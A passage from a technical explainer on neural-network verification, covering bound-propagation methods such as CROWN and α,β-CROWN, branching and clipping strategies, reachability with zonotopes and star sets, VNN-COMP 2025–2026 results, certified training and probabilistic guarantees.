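A 99.99% reduction means the program ran about 10,000 times faster, and a 96.04% reduction means it ran about 25 times faster. Halving the depth can have such a large effect because each extra level can double the number of boxes. A full tree that is 26 levels deep ends in 67 million boxes, while one that is 13 levels deep ends in 8,192. The monotonicity shortcut made ReluVal only about 1.2 times faster.

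### From five inputs to 784

ReluVal was much less successful with images. Wang and colleagues tried it on a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.28% test accuracy. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel) and two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs. They tested local robustness on 1,000 test images. ReluVal proved 956 robust when every pixel could change by at most 1, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. It proved 721 robust when the limit was 2, and the number soon approached zero with larger limits. ReluVal timed out on some of the remaining images, so not all of them are known to be images that someone could alter to fool the network.

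The paper's introduction gives a different figure, with 39.4% of 5,000 images proved robust to changes of up to 5. This figure probably combines the results for limits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the same 1,000 images. If so, there were 1,970 proofs in all, 1,677 of them for the two smallest limits.

With 784 inputs, splitting one pixel's interval hardly narrows the output range, and splitting every pixel's interval once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether tighter bounds would be enough. They gave ReluVal Neurify's tighter bounds but still had it split inputs. This version settled 15% more cases on average, but it still usually timed out when the pixels could change by larger amounts. Neurify, which uses the same bounds but splits on unstable ReLUs, as Reluplex did, settled up to 65% more.

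## How do the strongest verifiers of 2025 and 2026 work?

Neurify combined ReluVal's formulas with Reluplex's splits on ReLUs. Wang and colleagues report that it was on average 5,000 times faster than Reluplex and 20 times faster than ReluVal. Most leading verifiers now follow the same plan, using branch and bound with fast linear bounds in each case. They differ mainly in how they tighten the bounds and what they split.

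### Two lines around a ReLU

A ReLU is unstable if the sum z entering it can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. For such a ReLU, ReluVal often uses a constant upper bound, which no longer depends on the network's inputs. Newer verifiers keep that dependence by enclosing the ReLU's graph between two straight lines over the range from l to u.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

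ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The graph bends upwards at zero, so it cannot rise above the straight line between its ends. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

This holds because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The two lines form a relaxation that allows every true output of the ReLU and some values it cannot produce.

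The function h(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, for x from −1 to 1, illustrates the benefit. It equals 0.5|x|, so its true range is 0 to 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lines with α = 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lines with α = 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lines with α = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Splitting at x = 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and subtracting 0.5x from it leaves 0.5 for every x. The lower line gives αx − 0.5x = (α − 0.5)x, whose minimum over the box is −|α − 0.5|. This bound is exact when α = 0.5. Splitting at zero is also exact, because h is 0.5x for positive x and −0.5x for negative x, but it creates two cases to check.

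Neurify always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l), which is 0.5 in this example. Wang and colleagues call this the tightest possible choice because it minimizes the maximum distance from the true function. But the best slope also depends on what the rest of the network does with the ReLU's output. If the network computed only ReLU(x) over the same box, a slope of 0.5 would give a lower bound of −0.5, while a slope of 0 would give the exact minimum, 0.

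### Working backwards from the output

CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, applies these lines from the output back to the inputs. Suppose y is a combination of outputs that must not be negative, such as the score of the correct label minus the score of another. To find a lower bound on y:

1. Write y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
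2. Replace each ReLU's output with an expression in its incoming sum z. For an active ReLU this is z, and for an inactive one it is 0. For an unstable one, use the lower line if its coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum of the preceding layer's outputs that defines it, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain. The result has the form y ≥ w·x + b.
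5. Find the minimum of w·x + b over the box, using the lower end of each input's interval if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative.

In the example, ReLU(x) has coefficient 1, so step 2 uses the lower line. An upper bound on h comes from running the same steps on −h, where the coefficient is −1 and step 2 uses the upper line.

Step 2 needs the range [l, u] of every sum that enters a ReLU. The verifier computes these ranges with the same procedure, starting with the first layer and treating each hidden sum in turn as y.

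Collecting terms before choosing a line avoids some of the errors introduced by a forward pass. Suppose two later nodes each add the output of the same unstable ReLU, and the network subtracts one node from the other. The two contributions cancel in the backward pass, so the ReLU adds no error to the bound. ReluVal would instead subtract the ReLU's upper expression from its lower one, leaving an error in the bound.

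### Choosing the slopes

CROWN's usual rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. The rule is quick, but either value gives only −0.5 in the example. The rule can also loosen a bound when the range of a ReLU's input narrows. If the network computes ReLU(x) for x between −2 and 1.9, the rule sets α to 0 and the lower bound is 0. If the range shrinks to −1.8 to 1.9, the rule sets α to 1 and the lower bound falls to −1.8. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that bounds can loosen in this way after a split.

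α-CROWN, from 2021, adjusts the slopes to suit the query. It starts with some value for each slope, calculates the bound, works out how the bound would change with each slope, and moves all of them in the direction that raises it. In the example, this moves α from 0 towards 0.5 and the bound from −0.5 towards 0. Every set of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without risking a false proof. The calculation is the same kind that trains networks, and it runs well on graphics processors (GPUs).

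The upper line's slope can't be adjusted because l and u determine the line completely. To tighten the line, a verifier has to narrow the range between l and u or split the ReLU.

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, computes linear bounds for smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid as well as for ReLUs, according to its developers' description in Kaulen and colleagues. It can also split these smooth functions, and the split point need not be zero. For smaller ReLU networks, it sometimes uses the mixed-integer translation described earlier, with α-CROWN's ranges in place of a very large constant M.

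### Carrying splits into the bound

*Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a branch-and-bound subproblem as a part of the input region together with a list of ReLUs whose states the search has fixed. Fixing a ReLU's state makes its output exactly linear, but the bound must also account for which inputs belong to the subproblem.

In the example, h(x) = 0.5x in the active case, but its minimum over the whole box is still −0.5, at x = −1, which belongs to the other case. With a single input, one could cut the box at zero. But in a deep network, the inputs that satisfy z ≥ 0 for a hidden sum z usually form a region with slanted or bent edges, which is not a box.

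β-CROWN, also from 2021, adds the condition to the formula. In the active case x ≥ 0, so for any β ≥ 0,

0.5x ≥ 0.5x − βx.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole box is −|0.5 − β|. With β = 0.5 it is 0, which is exact. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to move a condition into the function being minimised. As with α, the bound is valid for any permitted value of β, so the verifier can improve both by the same gradual adjustment.

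Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give the general formula for one condition. Let the box have centre x̂ and half-widths ε, and suppose we want the minimum of w·x + b over the inputs with g·x + d ≤ 0. If such inputs exist, the answer is the largest value, over all β ≥ 0, of

(w + βg)·x̂ − Σ |wⱼ + βgⱼ| εⱼ + b + βd.

With one condition, the only unknown is its multiplier β, even if the problem has thousands of inputs. The function is piecewise linear, so the program can find its maximum by sorting the points where the pieces meet. With several conditions, the program improves one multiplier at a time. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even though they stopped it after ten steps. The two gave similarly accurate bounds.

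The multipliers also make the search complete, at least in exact arithmetic. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network and all the conditions are linear, and the best multipliers give the true minimum for that case. Practical verifiers are designed to finish long before every ReLU is fixed. According to Davis and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first tries a gradient-based attack, then computes bounds without any splits, and only then runs branch and bound. On four sets of image queries that Davis and Wu tested, the attack found all 307 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN reported.

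### Inputs or ReLUs?

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN usually split the inputs for ACAS Xu, which has five, as ReluVal did. They usually split ReLUs for image networks, as Neurify did.

Verifiers differ in whether they split inputs or ReLUs. According to their developers' descriptions in Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, while CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at the same time.

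The first ReLU split affects the whole search below it, so verifiers use some computation to choose it. A common method, BaBSR, uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would tighten them. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), the standard method in α,β-CROWN, takes the best candidates from BaBSR, tries each split, and compares the resulting bounds.

Davis and colleagues extend this to two levels of trial splits, but only near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice adds the most work. In Marabou, they score a split by how many other ReLUs it fixes. If it fixes p ReLUs in one case and q in the other, the score is pq/(p + q + 1). Fixing five in each case scores 2.3, while fixing nine in one and one in the other scores 0.8. The second split is worse because it leaves one case almost as hard as the original query.

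On 235 difficult queries about patterns of active ReLUs, this raised the number that Marabou solved from 30 to 47, a gain of 57%. That figure may owe something to chance. With the depth setting at 5 Marabou solved 47 queries, but with 4 or 6 it solved 36. On the larger digit-recognition networks the method made little difference. In α,β-CROWN it solved two more queries across six networks and cut the average time for proofs that needed branching by 8 to 22%, judging by the average times. (The paper gives 15 to 24%, perhaps because it averages the speedups of individual queries.)

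### Splitting where the proof went wrong

When a lower bound fails to prove the property, step 5 of the backward pass also identifies the input where the bound is lowest. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses this input to choose the next split. The method first runs the network on the input to check whether it is a real counterexample. If it isn't, the lines around some ReLU must be too far from the true function at that point.

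Suppose two ReLUs have equal influence on the output, and their incoming sums range over [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. If the failed bound is lowest where these sums are 8 and 0, the upper lines exceed the true outputs by 1 and 2, so splitting the second ReLU removes a larger error even though its range is narrower. Li and colleagues multiply this error by the ReLU's coefficient in the backward pass. They count only errors from upper lines because α-CROWN can already adjust the lower ones.

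They tested the method inside α,β-CROWN on networks that classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The table shows the average number of branches and average time.

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
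| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

Reducing the number of branches from 1,699 to 8 saved less than three seconds per query. On two networks, the new method needed more branches than BaBSR. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and the least time on three. The averages depend on a few hard queries. On the Deep network, for example, half the queries needed at most one branch even with BaBSR.

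*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BMiner, a tool that keeps the usual order of splits but avoids calculating bounds after every one. As the search fixes more ReLUs along a path, the lower bound usually rises until it passes zero, which proves the case. BMiner estimates the depth at which this will happen. If the bound is −12 at the start and −8 after four splits, it has risen by an average of 1 per split and should reach zero after about 12 splits in total. BMiner jumps to that depth, checks the bound there, and searches nearby for the first depth where the proof succeeds.

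When BMiner jumps over three splits, its proof still covers every case. If it proves the case where ReLUs 1, 2 and 3 are all active, it adds the three remaining cases to its list: 1 inactive; 1 active and 2 inactive; and 1 and 2 active but 3 inactive. The jump saves the bound calculations at the intermediate steps.

The bound does not always rise, for the reason explained above. It never fell along 97 to 99% of the paths on four of the five networks Ren and colleagues tested, but along only 72% on the fifth. The better of BMiner's two versions still reduced the average time by 17 to 29%. On individual queries, its effect ranged from a 45% reduction to a 17% increase. The time increases when a jump goes too far. Out of 500 queries, BMiner settled 385 and α,β-CROWN 371. These runs used CPUs, so the savings might differ on a GPU, where α,β-CROWN can check many subproblems at once.

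### Cutting planes

A conflict clause records that some combination of ReLU states is impossible. A *cutting plane* expresses this as a linear inequality that holds for every actual behaviour of the network but rules out some false behaviours that the relaxation allows.

Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if two particular ReLUs are active and 0 if they are inactive. Before the search splits these ReLUs, the relaxation allows values in between, such as r₁ = r₂ = 0.8. If the verifier has shown that a counterexample cannot make both ReLUs active, it can add

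r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1.

This excludes the pair (0.8, 0.8) and may improve the bound in subproblems where neither ReLU has been split, whereas a conflict clause helps only after the search has fixed one of them.

α,β-CROWN includes two methods of this kind. GCP-CROWN lets the backward pass take account of any cutting plane, again by means of multipliers, and BICCOS derives cutting planes from branches that the search has already proved impossible. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, BICCOS raised the number of proofs on one set of image queries from 20 to 25, where at most 29 were possible. On most of the other sets it added a few.

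A cutting plane that involves twenty ReLUs excludes very little, because all twenty must be in the wrong state to violate it. Davis and Wu shorten such cuts by removing a state when the others imply it, using implications they collect before the search starts. Across four sets of image queries, their full method raised the number of α,β-CROWN's proofs from 405 to 414. On one set, it reduced the average number of subproblems from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average proof time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

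Their method also combines the results from the two cases of a trial split. If a second ReLU must be active in both cases, it must be active for all inputs, because every input belongs to at least one of the cases. Davis and Wu prove that this step is sound. Davis and colleagues had left it out of α,β-CROWN, calling it unsound because CROWN's bounds can loosen after a split. Looser bounds can make the step less useful, but they are still valid.

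### Removing the inputs already proved

A bound that is too weak to prove the property on a whole box of inputs often still proves it on part of the box. Clip-and-Verify, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, removes that part before the search continues.

Suppose h(x) must be at least −0.1 for x between −1 and 1. With α = 0, the backward pass gives h(x) ≥ −0.5x. This bound is too weak at x = 1, but it proves the requirement for every x up to 0.2, so only the inputs from 0.2 to 1 remain. The ReLU is active on all of them, so h(x) = 0.5x, which is positive there, and the next calculation completes the proof.

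With several inputs, the unproved part usually has a slanted edge. *Relaxed clipping* replaces that part with the smallest box that contains it, using one short formula per input. *Complete clipping* keeps the slanted edge as a condition and uses the multiplier formula above to tighten the ranges of chosen ReLUs inside the network. Both also work when the verifier splits ReLUs, because each split gives a linear condition on the inputs.

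This addresses a weakness in earlier versions of the tool, which kept the [l, u] ranges computed at the start because recalculating them all with full backward passes after each split would take too long. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with about 6,200 hidden nodes, where a full recalculation takes ten seconds per subproblem, while reusing the old linear formulas on a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

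Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems on the ACAS Xu queries from 7.15 million to 1.53 million, and the number of proofs rose from 138 to 139. It reduced the subproblems by 96% on a set of queries about controller stability. But fewer subproblems do not always mean a faster proof. On ACAS Xu, relaxed clipping needed 2.56 million subproblems but finished in 150 seconds, compared with 169 for complete clipping. On a set of networks from computer systems, complete clipping took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping.

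Clipping was most useful on very large searches. Without clipping, one query about a drone controller was unfinished after three days, but α,β-CROWN proved it in 22 hours with complete clipping, after examining 1.1 billion subproblems. On a harder version, the search finished within three days only with complete clipping.

### Clause learning with fast bounds

NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, is structurally closer to Reluplex. Like PICID, it separates the logic from the arithmetic and learns conflict clauses, but it uses fast approximate bounds and solves linear programs with Gurobi. Its developers say it needs no tuning for particular benchmarks.

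Elsaleh and colleagues used Marabou to test the reuse of conflicts across queries on three tasks. The first was to find how far an image can change before the network labels it differently. Across 1,000 images of digits, reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images settled within the time limit from 160 to 185.

The second task was to prove properties of a spacecraft docking system by splitting the input region. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. In the third task, the program searched for a small set of pixels that determines an image's label whatever the other pixels are. Reuse only reduced the average size of this set from 849 pixels to 844.

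### Zonotopes and star sets

CORA, PyRAT, nnenum and NNV use a different approach, *reachability analysis*, which follows a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer and then checks whether the resulting set of outputs overlaps the forbidden region. The main question is how to describe the sets.

A zonotope consists of a centre and a number of directions, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. In the example, the input is simply x = e₁. Around the ReLU we can draw two parallel lines, 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. The output then lies within 0.25 of their midpoint, so the zonotope for it is

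0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂,

where e₂ is a new variable that stands for the error. Subtracting 0.5x removes e₁ and leaves 0.25 + 0.25e₂, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. This is exact, because the shared variable e₁ records that both terms depend on the same input. Each unstable ReLU adds another error variable, however, so the description grows and can become imprecise.

CORA sends many zonotopes through the network at once on a GPU. It also encloses the inputs that might still violate the property, which shrinks the region left to search, much as clipping does. PyRAT offers several kinds of zonotope and chooses among them based on the benchmark.

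A *star set* has the same form as a zonotope, but its variables may have to satisfy further linear conditions. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier can split the star into two, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. This is exact, but the number of stars can double each time. Alternatively, it can keep one star and add a variable f for the ReLU's output, with three conditions:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, and f ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

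Verifiers based on linear programming enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle. A linear program then finds the lowest output the triangle allows. In the example, this output is 0, the same bound that α-CROWN reaches with α = 0.5. The linear program uses both lower edges of the triangle, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ z, so it has no slope to choose. α-CROWN in effect combines the two edges into one, with α as the weight on f ≥ z, which avoids solving a linear program.

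nnenum starts with cheap approximations and turns to exact stars when they fail. NNV, developed at Vanderbilt University, first tests a fixed number of sample inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries successively tighter star sets, ending with the exact method where the network is small enough. With exact stars, it can also compute the complete set of inputs that violate a property, where most verifiers return a single counterexample. For larger networks, its developers have added a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that estimates the range of outputs from samples. That method gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so its positive answers are not proofs in the sense used here.

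## How large a network and how wide a region can be verified today?

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, last held in Lisbon in July 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. It settled every ACAS Xu query and every query about an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). But it failed to settle more than a third of the queries about two image classifiers with only about 70,000 parameters each.

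### How the competition works

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of queries that each have a time limit, and the competing teams vote on them. A benchmark enters the main ("regular") track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the "extended" track if fewer do but it gets at least one vote. The time limits in a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 went over.

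The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines that cost the same. Teams can choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, or one with fewer cores and a GPU. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the same type of machine, with 32 cores and a 24 GB GPU.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, with no bonus for speed. Guessing therefore raises its score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on it.

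The points in each benchmark are then rescaled so that the best tool gets 100, which means one query from a benchmark of 18 counts as much as 60 from a benchmark of 1,080. The table combines the 2026 results with the 2025 scores from Kaulen and colleagues. The 2025 edition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks and ranked seven tools. The 2026 edition had 24 and six.

| Tool | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Queries settled in 2026 (of 3,373) | 2025 score (of 1,600) |
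|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,566.9 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | did not enter |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,430.2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 796.4 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 987.2 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 593.3 |

α,β-CROWN had already won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues, who help to develop it. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth partly because of the penalties. It settled 963 of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, but the organisers rejected 86 other answers, which reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

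The runner-up in 2026 was a new tool, vibecheck, which received no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, such as zonotopes, star sets and adjustable slopes, with its own branch and bound on a GPU.

These results are not success rates for neural networks in general, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and several proposers removed the easiest queries so that the remaining ones would show differences between the tools.

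### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

In 2017, Reluplex took days on some ACAS Xu properties and timed out on five queries. The competition now allows 116 seconds per query. Its 186 ACAS Xu queries cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. CORA settled 184, and NeuralSAT and nnenum settled 183 each. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because Katz and colleagues never meant properties 2, 3 and 4 to apply to all 45 networks.

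The first 45 queries appear to check property 1 on each network. PyRAT proved each of them in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, excluding startup time. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network. Newer hardware and better bounds each explain part of the difference. SuperSimple, which never splits a query, still proved 54 of the 139 true properties and found 38 of the 47 counterexamples.

Checking these networks is now a tutorial exercise. MathWorks has provided one for MATLAB users, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, since the R2026a release.

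### Why the number of parameters misleads

The table lists six benchmarks from 2026 in order of their largest network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | about 30 s | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
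| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | about 10 min | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

PyRAT did far better on the largest network than on the smallest.

VGG-16 classifies photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Some of the 18 properties let a single pixel change, while others let every pixel change. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three, probably those that let the most pixels change, took it about 18 minutes each. vibecheck proved one of those three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none of them.

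A one-pixel change is easy to verify because it has little effect on most of the network. The first hidden layer of VGG-16 has 3.2 million nodes, 64 for each pixel position, and each node receives only a three-by-three patch of pixels. A single pixel can therefore affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 nodes in that layer. It affects a larger share of the later layers, but usually only slightly, so few ReLUs become unstable.

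In the vision transformer queries, all 3,072 input values may change, each by up to 1/255 of its full range. Transformers are also harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU networks, in which the verifier multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights. A transformer also multiplies uncertain values by each other and passes them through softmax, which involves exponentials and division. Each of these operations needs its own relaxation, and the errors add up. The benchmark's designers had already made the networks unusually small, with two or three layers.

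ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, taking about a second for each. This may be right, but the competition provides little evidence for it. The designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a tool could answer "holds" every time without its errors being detected. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, and the organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

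### What makes a query hard

The number of inputs strongly affects whether a query can be settled. Of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN left open, 205 came from seven image benchmarks. In the seven benchmarks whose networks all have at most 30 inputs, it settled 1,470 of 1,471 queries, even though several of those networks are large. The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and their input region is the whole square from −2 to 2. With only two inputs to split, α,β-CROWN needed about eight seconds for proofs on the largest of these networks.

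Some researchers take advantage of this by describing images with a few numbers. In one benchmark, a generator network produces a picture of the road ahead from five numbers, one for the distance to a car and four that control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries. But such a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include everything a real camera would see.

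A wider region makes the bounds looser. If the sum entering a ReLU ranges from −w to w, the upper line of the relaxation exceeds the true function by as much as w/2, so doubling the width doubles the error. More ReLUs also become unstable, since a sum that equals 3 at the centre of the region can change sign only if it can move by more than 3 within the region. Sums can move further when more inputs may change. A sum that adds or subtracts all 3,072 values of a small photograph can move by 12 if each value may change by 1/255, but only by 0.004 if a single value may change.

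The number of *unstable ReLUs* can make a query harder even if the network's function stays the same. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes an existing query and rewrites the network so that it computes the same outputs with more unstable ReLUs. To see how this is possible, suppose the sum z entering a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is active and simply passes z on. One can replace it with

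2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which also equals z. But both of the new ReLUs are unstable, and at z = 2 the straight-line relaxation now gives an upper bound of 2.5 instead of 2, whatever slopes the verifier chooses. On a benchmark of 120 queries, some original and some rewritten in this way, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all of them. PyRAT settled 94.

The *margin* by which a property holds also matters, as it did for ReluVal. Because SuperSimple never splits a query, its results roughly indicate which properties have wide margins. On a benchmark of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark it proved none of 127, because the designers had removed every query that CROWN could prove without splitting.

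Thin margins may also explain why the drone controller is hard for many tools, despite having only 275 parameters. To prove that the drone settles at its resting point, the verifier has to show that a certain non-negative quantity falls at every step. Near that point the quantity is already small, so it can fall only slightly. PyRAT and NNV found most of the 12 counterexamples but proved none of the 68 true properties.

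### Training networks to be verifiable

Instead of waiting for better verifiers, one can train networks that are easier to verify. Ordinary training runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the scores are (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP), which Sven Gowal and colleagues proposed as a training method in 2018, also runs the network on a box around the example, using the interval arithmetic described earlier. It takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label, and calculates the loss for this worst case. Training then minimises a mixture of the two:

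(1 − κ) × loss on the example + κ × loss in the worst case,

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If the correct label still wins in the worst case, interval arithmetic alone proves local robustness for that example.

Training with interval bounds discourages weights whose effects cancel each other out, because interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation and gives too wide a range. Ordinary training does not discourage such weights. But networks often need some cancellation to fit complicated data, so the restriction reduces accuracy.

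Later methods try to reduce this drawback. CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden layers with intervals and the final scores with CROWN's tighter backward pass. MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss on the worst input an attack finds. The attack usually underestimates the worst-case loss and the intervals overestimate it, so a mixture can come closer than either.

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on each of them for 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.

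| Images and permitted change per value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

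Networks trained only for accuracy can label over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, though many of those networks are larger. Making a network verifiable therefore lowers its accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points for changes of up to 2/255 and by nearly 40 for changes of up to 8/255. Even the larger change is only about 3% of the range of each colour value, and people would hardly notice it in most photographs.

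The timeouts make it hard to tell which network is more robust. For changes of 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy. But if all the properties that timed out are true, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the images and the standard network on 72.6%. The timeouts across all six networks took about 35 days of computing time.

The networks trained for changes of 8/255 had the fewest timeouts, even though their regions were four times as wide as those for 2/255. Training for wider regions probably left them with fewer unstable ReLUs, but it also made them much less accurate.

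The newer training methods may not be much better than the old ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), Kaulen, Hadar Shavit and Holger Hoos searched systematically for good settings for each method and found that IBP and CROWN-IBP performed substantially better than earlier papers had reported. They also found that progress had stalled for larger permitted changes, and that some of the best trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy still came from older methods. They recommend training networks that can be verified quickly, rather than giving the verifier ever more time for small gains in certified accuracy.

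### Probabilistic guarantees

Another way to handle large networks is to accept a guarantee weaker than a proof. NNV and its new Python successor, n2v, offer methods based on conformal prediction. In the simplest version, one draws n inputs at random from the region, runs the network on each, and records the worst result, such as the smallest lead of the correct label over the others. The chance that another input drawn the same way gives a worse result is at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1% for n = 999, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the worst.

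This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so it works for networks that are far too large for a proof. But its result applies to a random input, whereas a proof covers every input. If all 999 draws missed the spike in the first section's example network, the statement about the next random input would still be correct even though the property is false.

The difference is greatest when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. In the earlier example, a sum adds or subtracts all 3,072 values of a photograph, each of which may change by up to 1/255. An attacker who chooses every change can move the sum by 12. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.13. If moving the sum by 1.2 were enough to change the label, an attacker would need only a tenth of the permitted change, but fewer than one random sample in a billion billion would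 change the label.

VNN-COMP awards the same 10 points for a "holds" answer from such a method as for a proof, unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, which also relies on samples but does not calculate a probability, earned points for 204 "holds" answers in 2026. It received two penalties across all its answers that year, and 55 in 2025.

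## Can the verifier's own answer be trusted?

The soundness theorems behind these methods assume exact arithmetic and bug-free code, but real verifiers round their numbers and can contain bugs. Even a correct proof usually applies to a version of the network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the network on a device rounds at every step.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 64-bit format, called double precision, keeps about 16 decimal digits, and the 32-bit format keeps about seven. After each operation, the computer normally rounds the result to the nearest number it can store.

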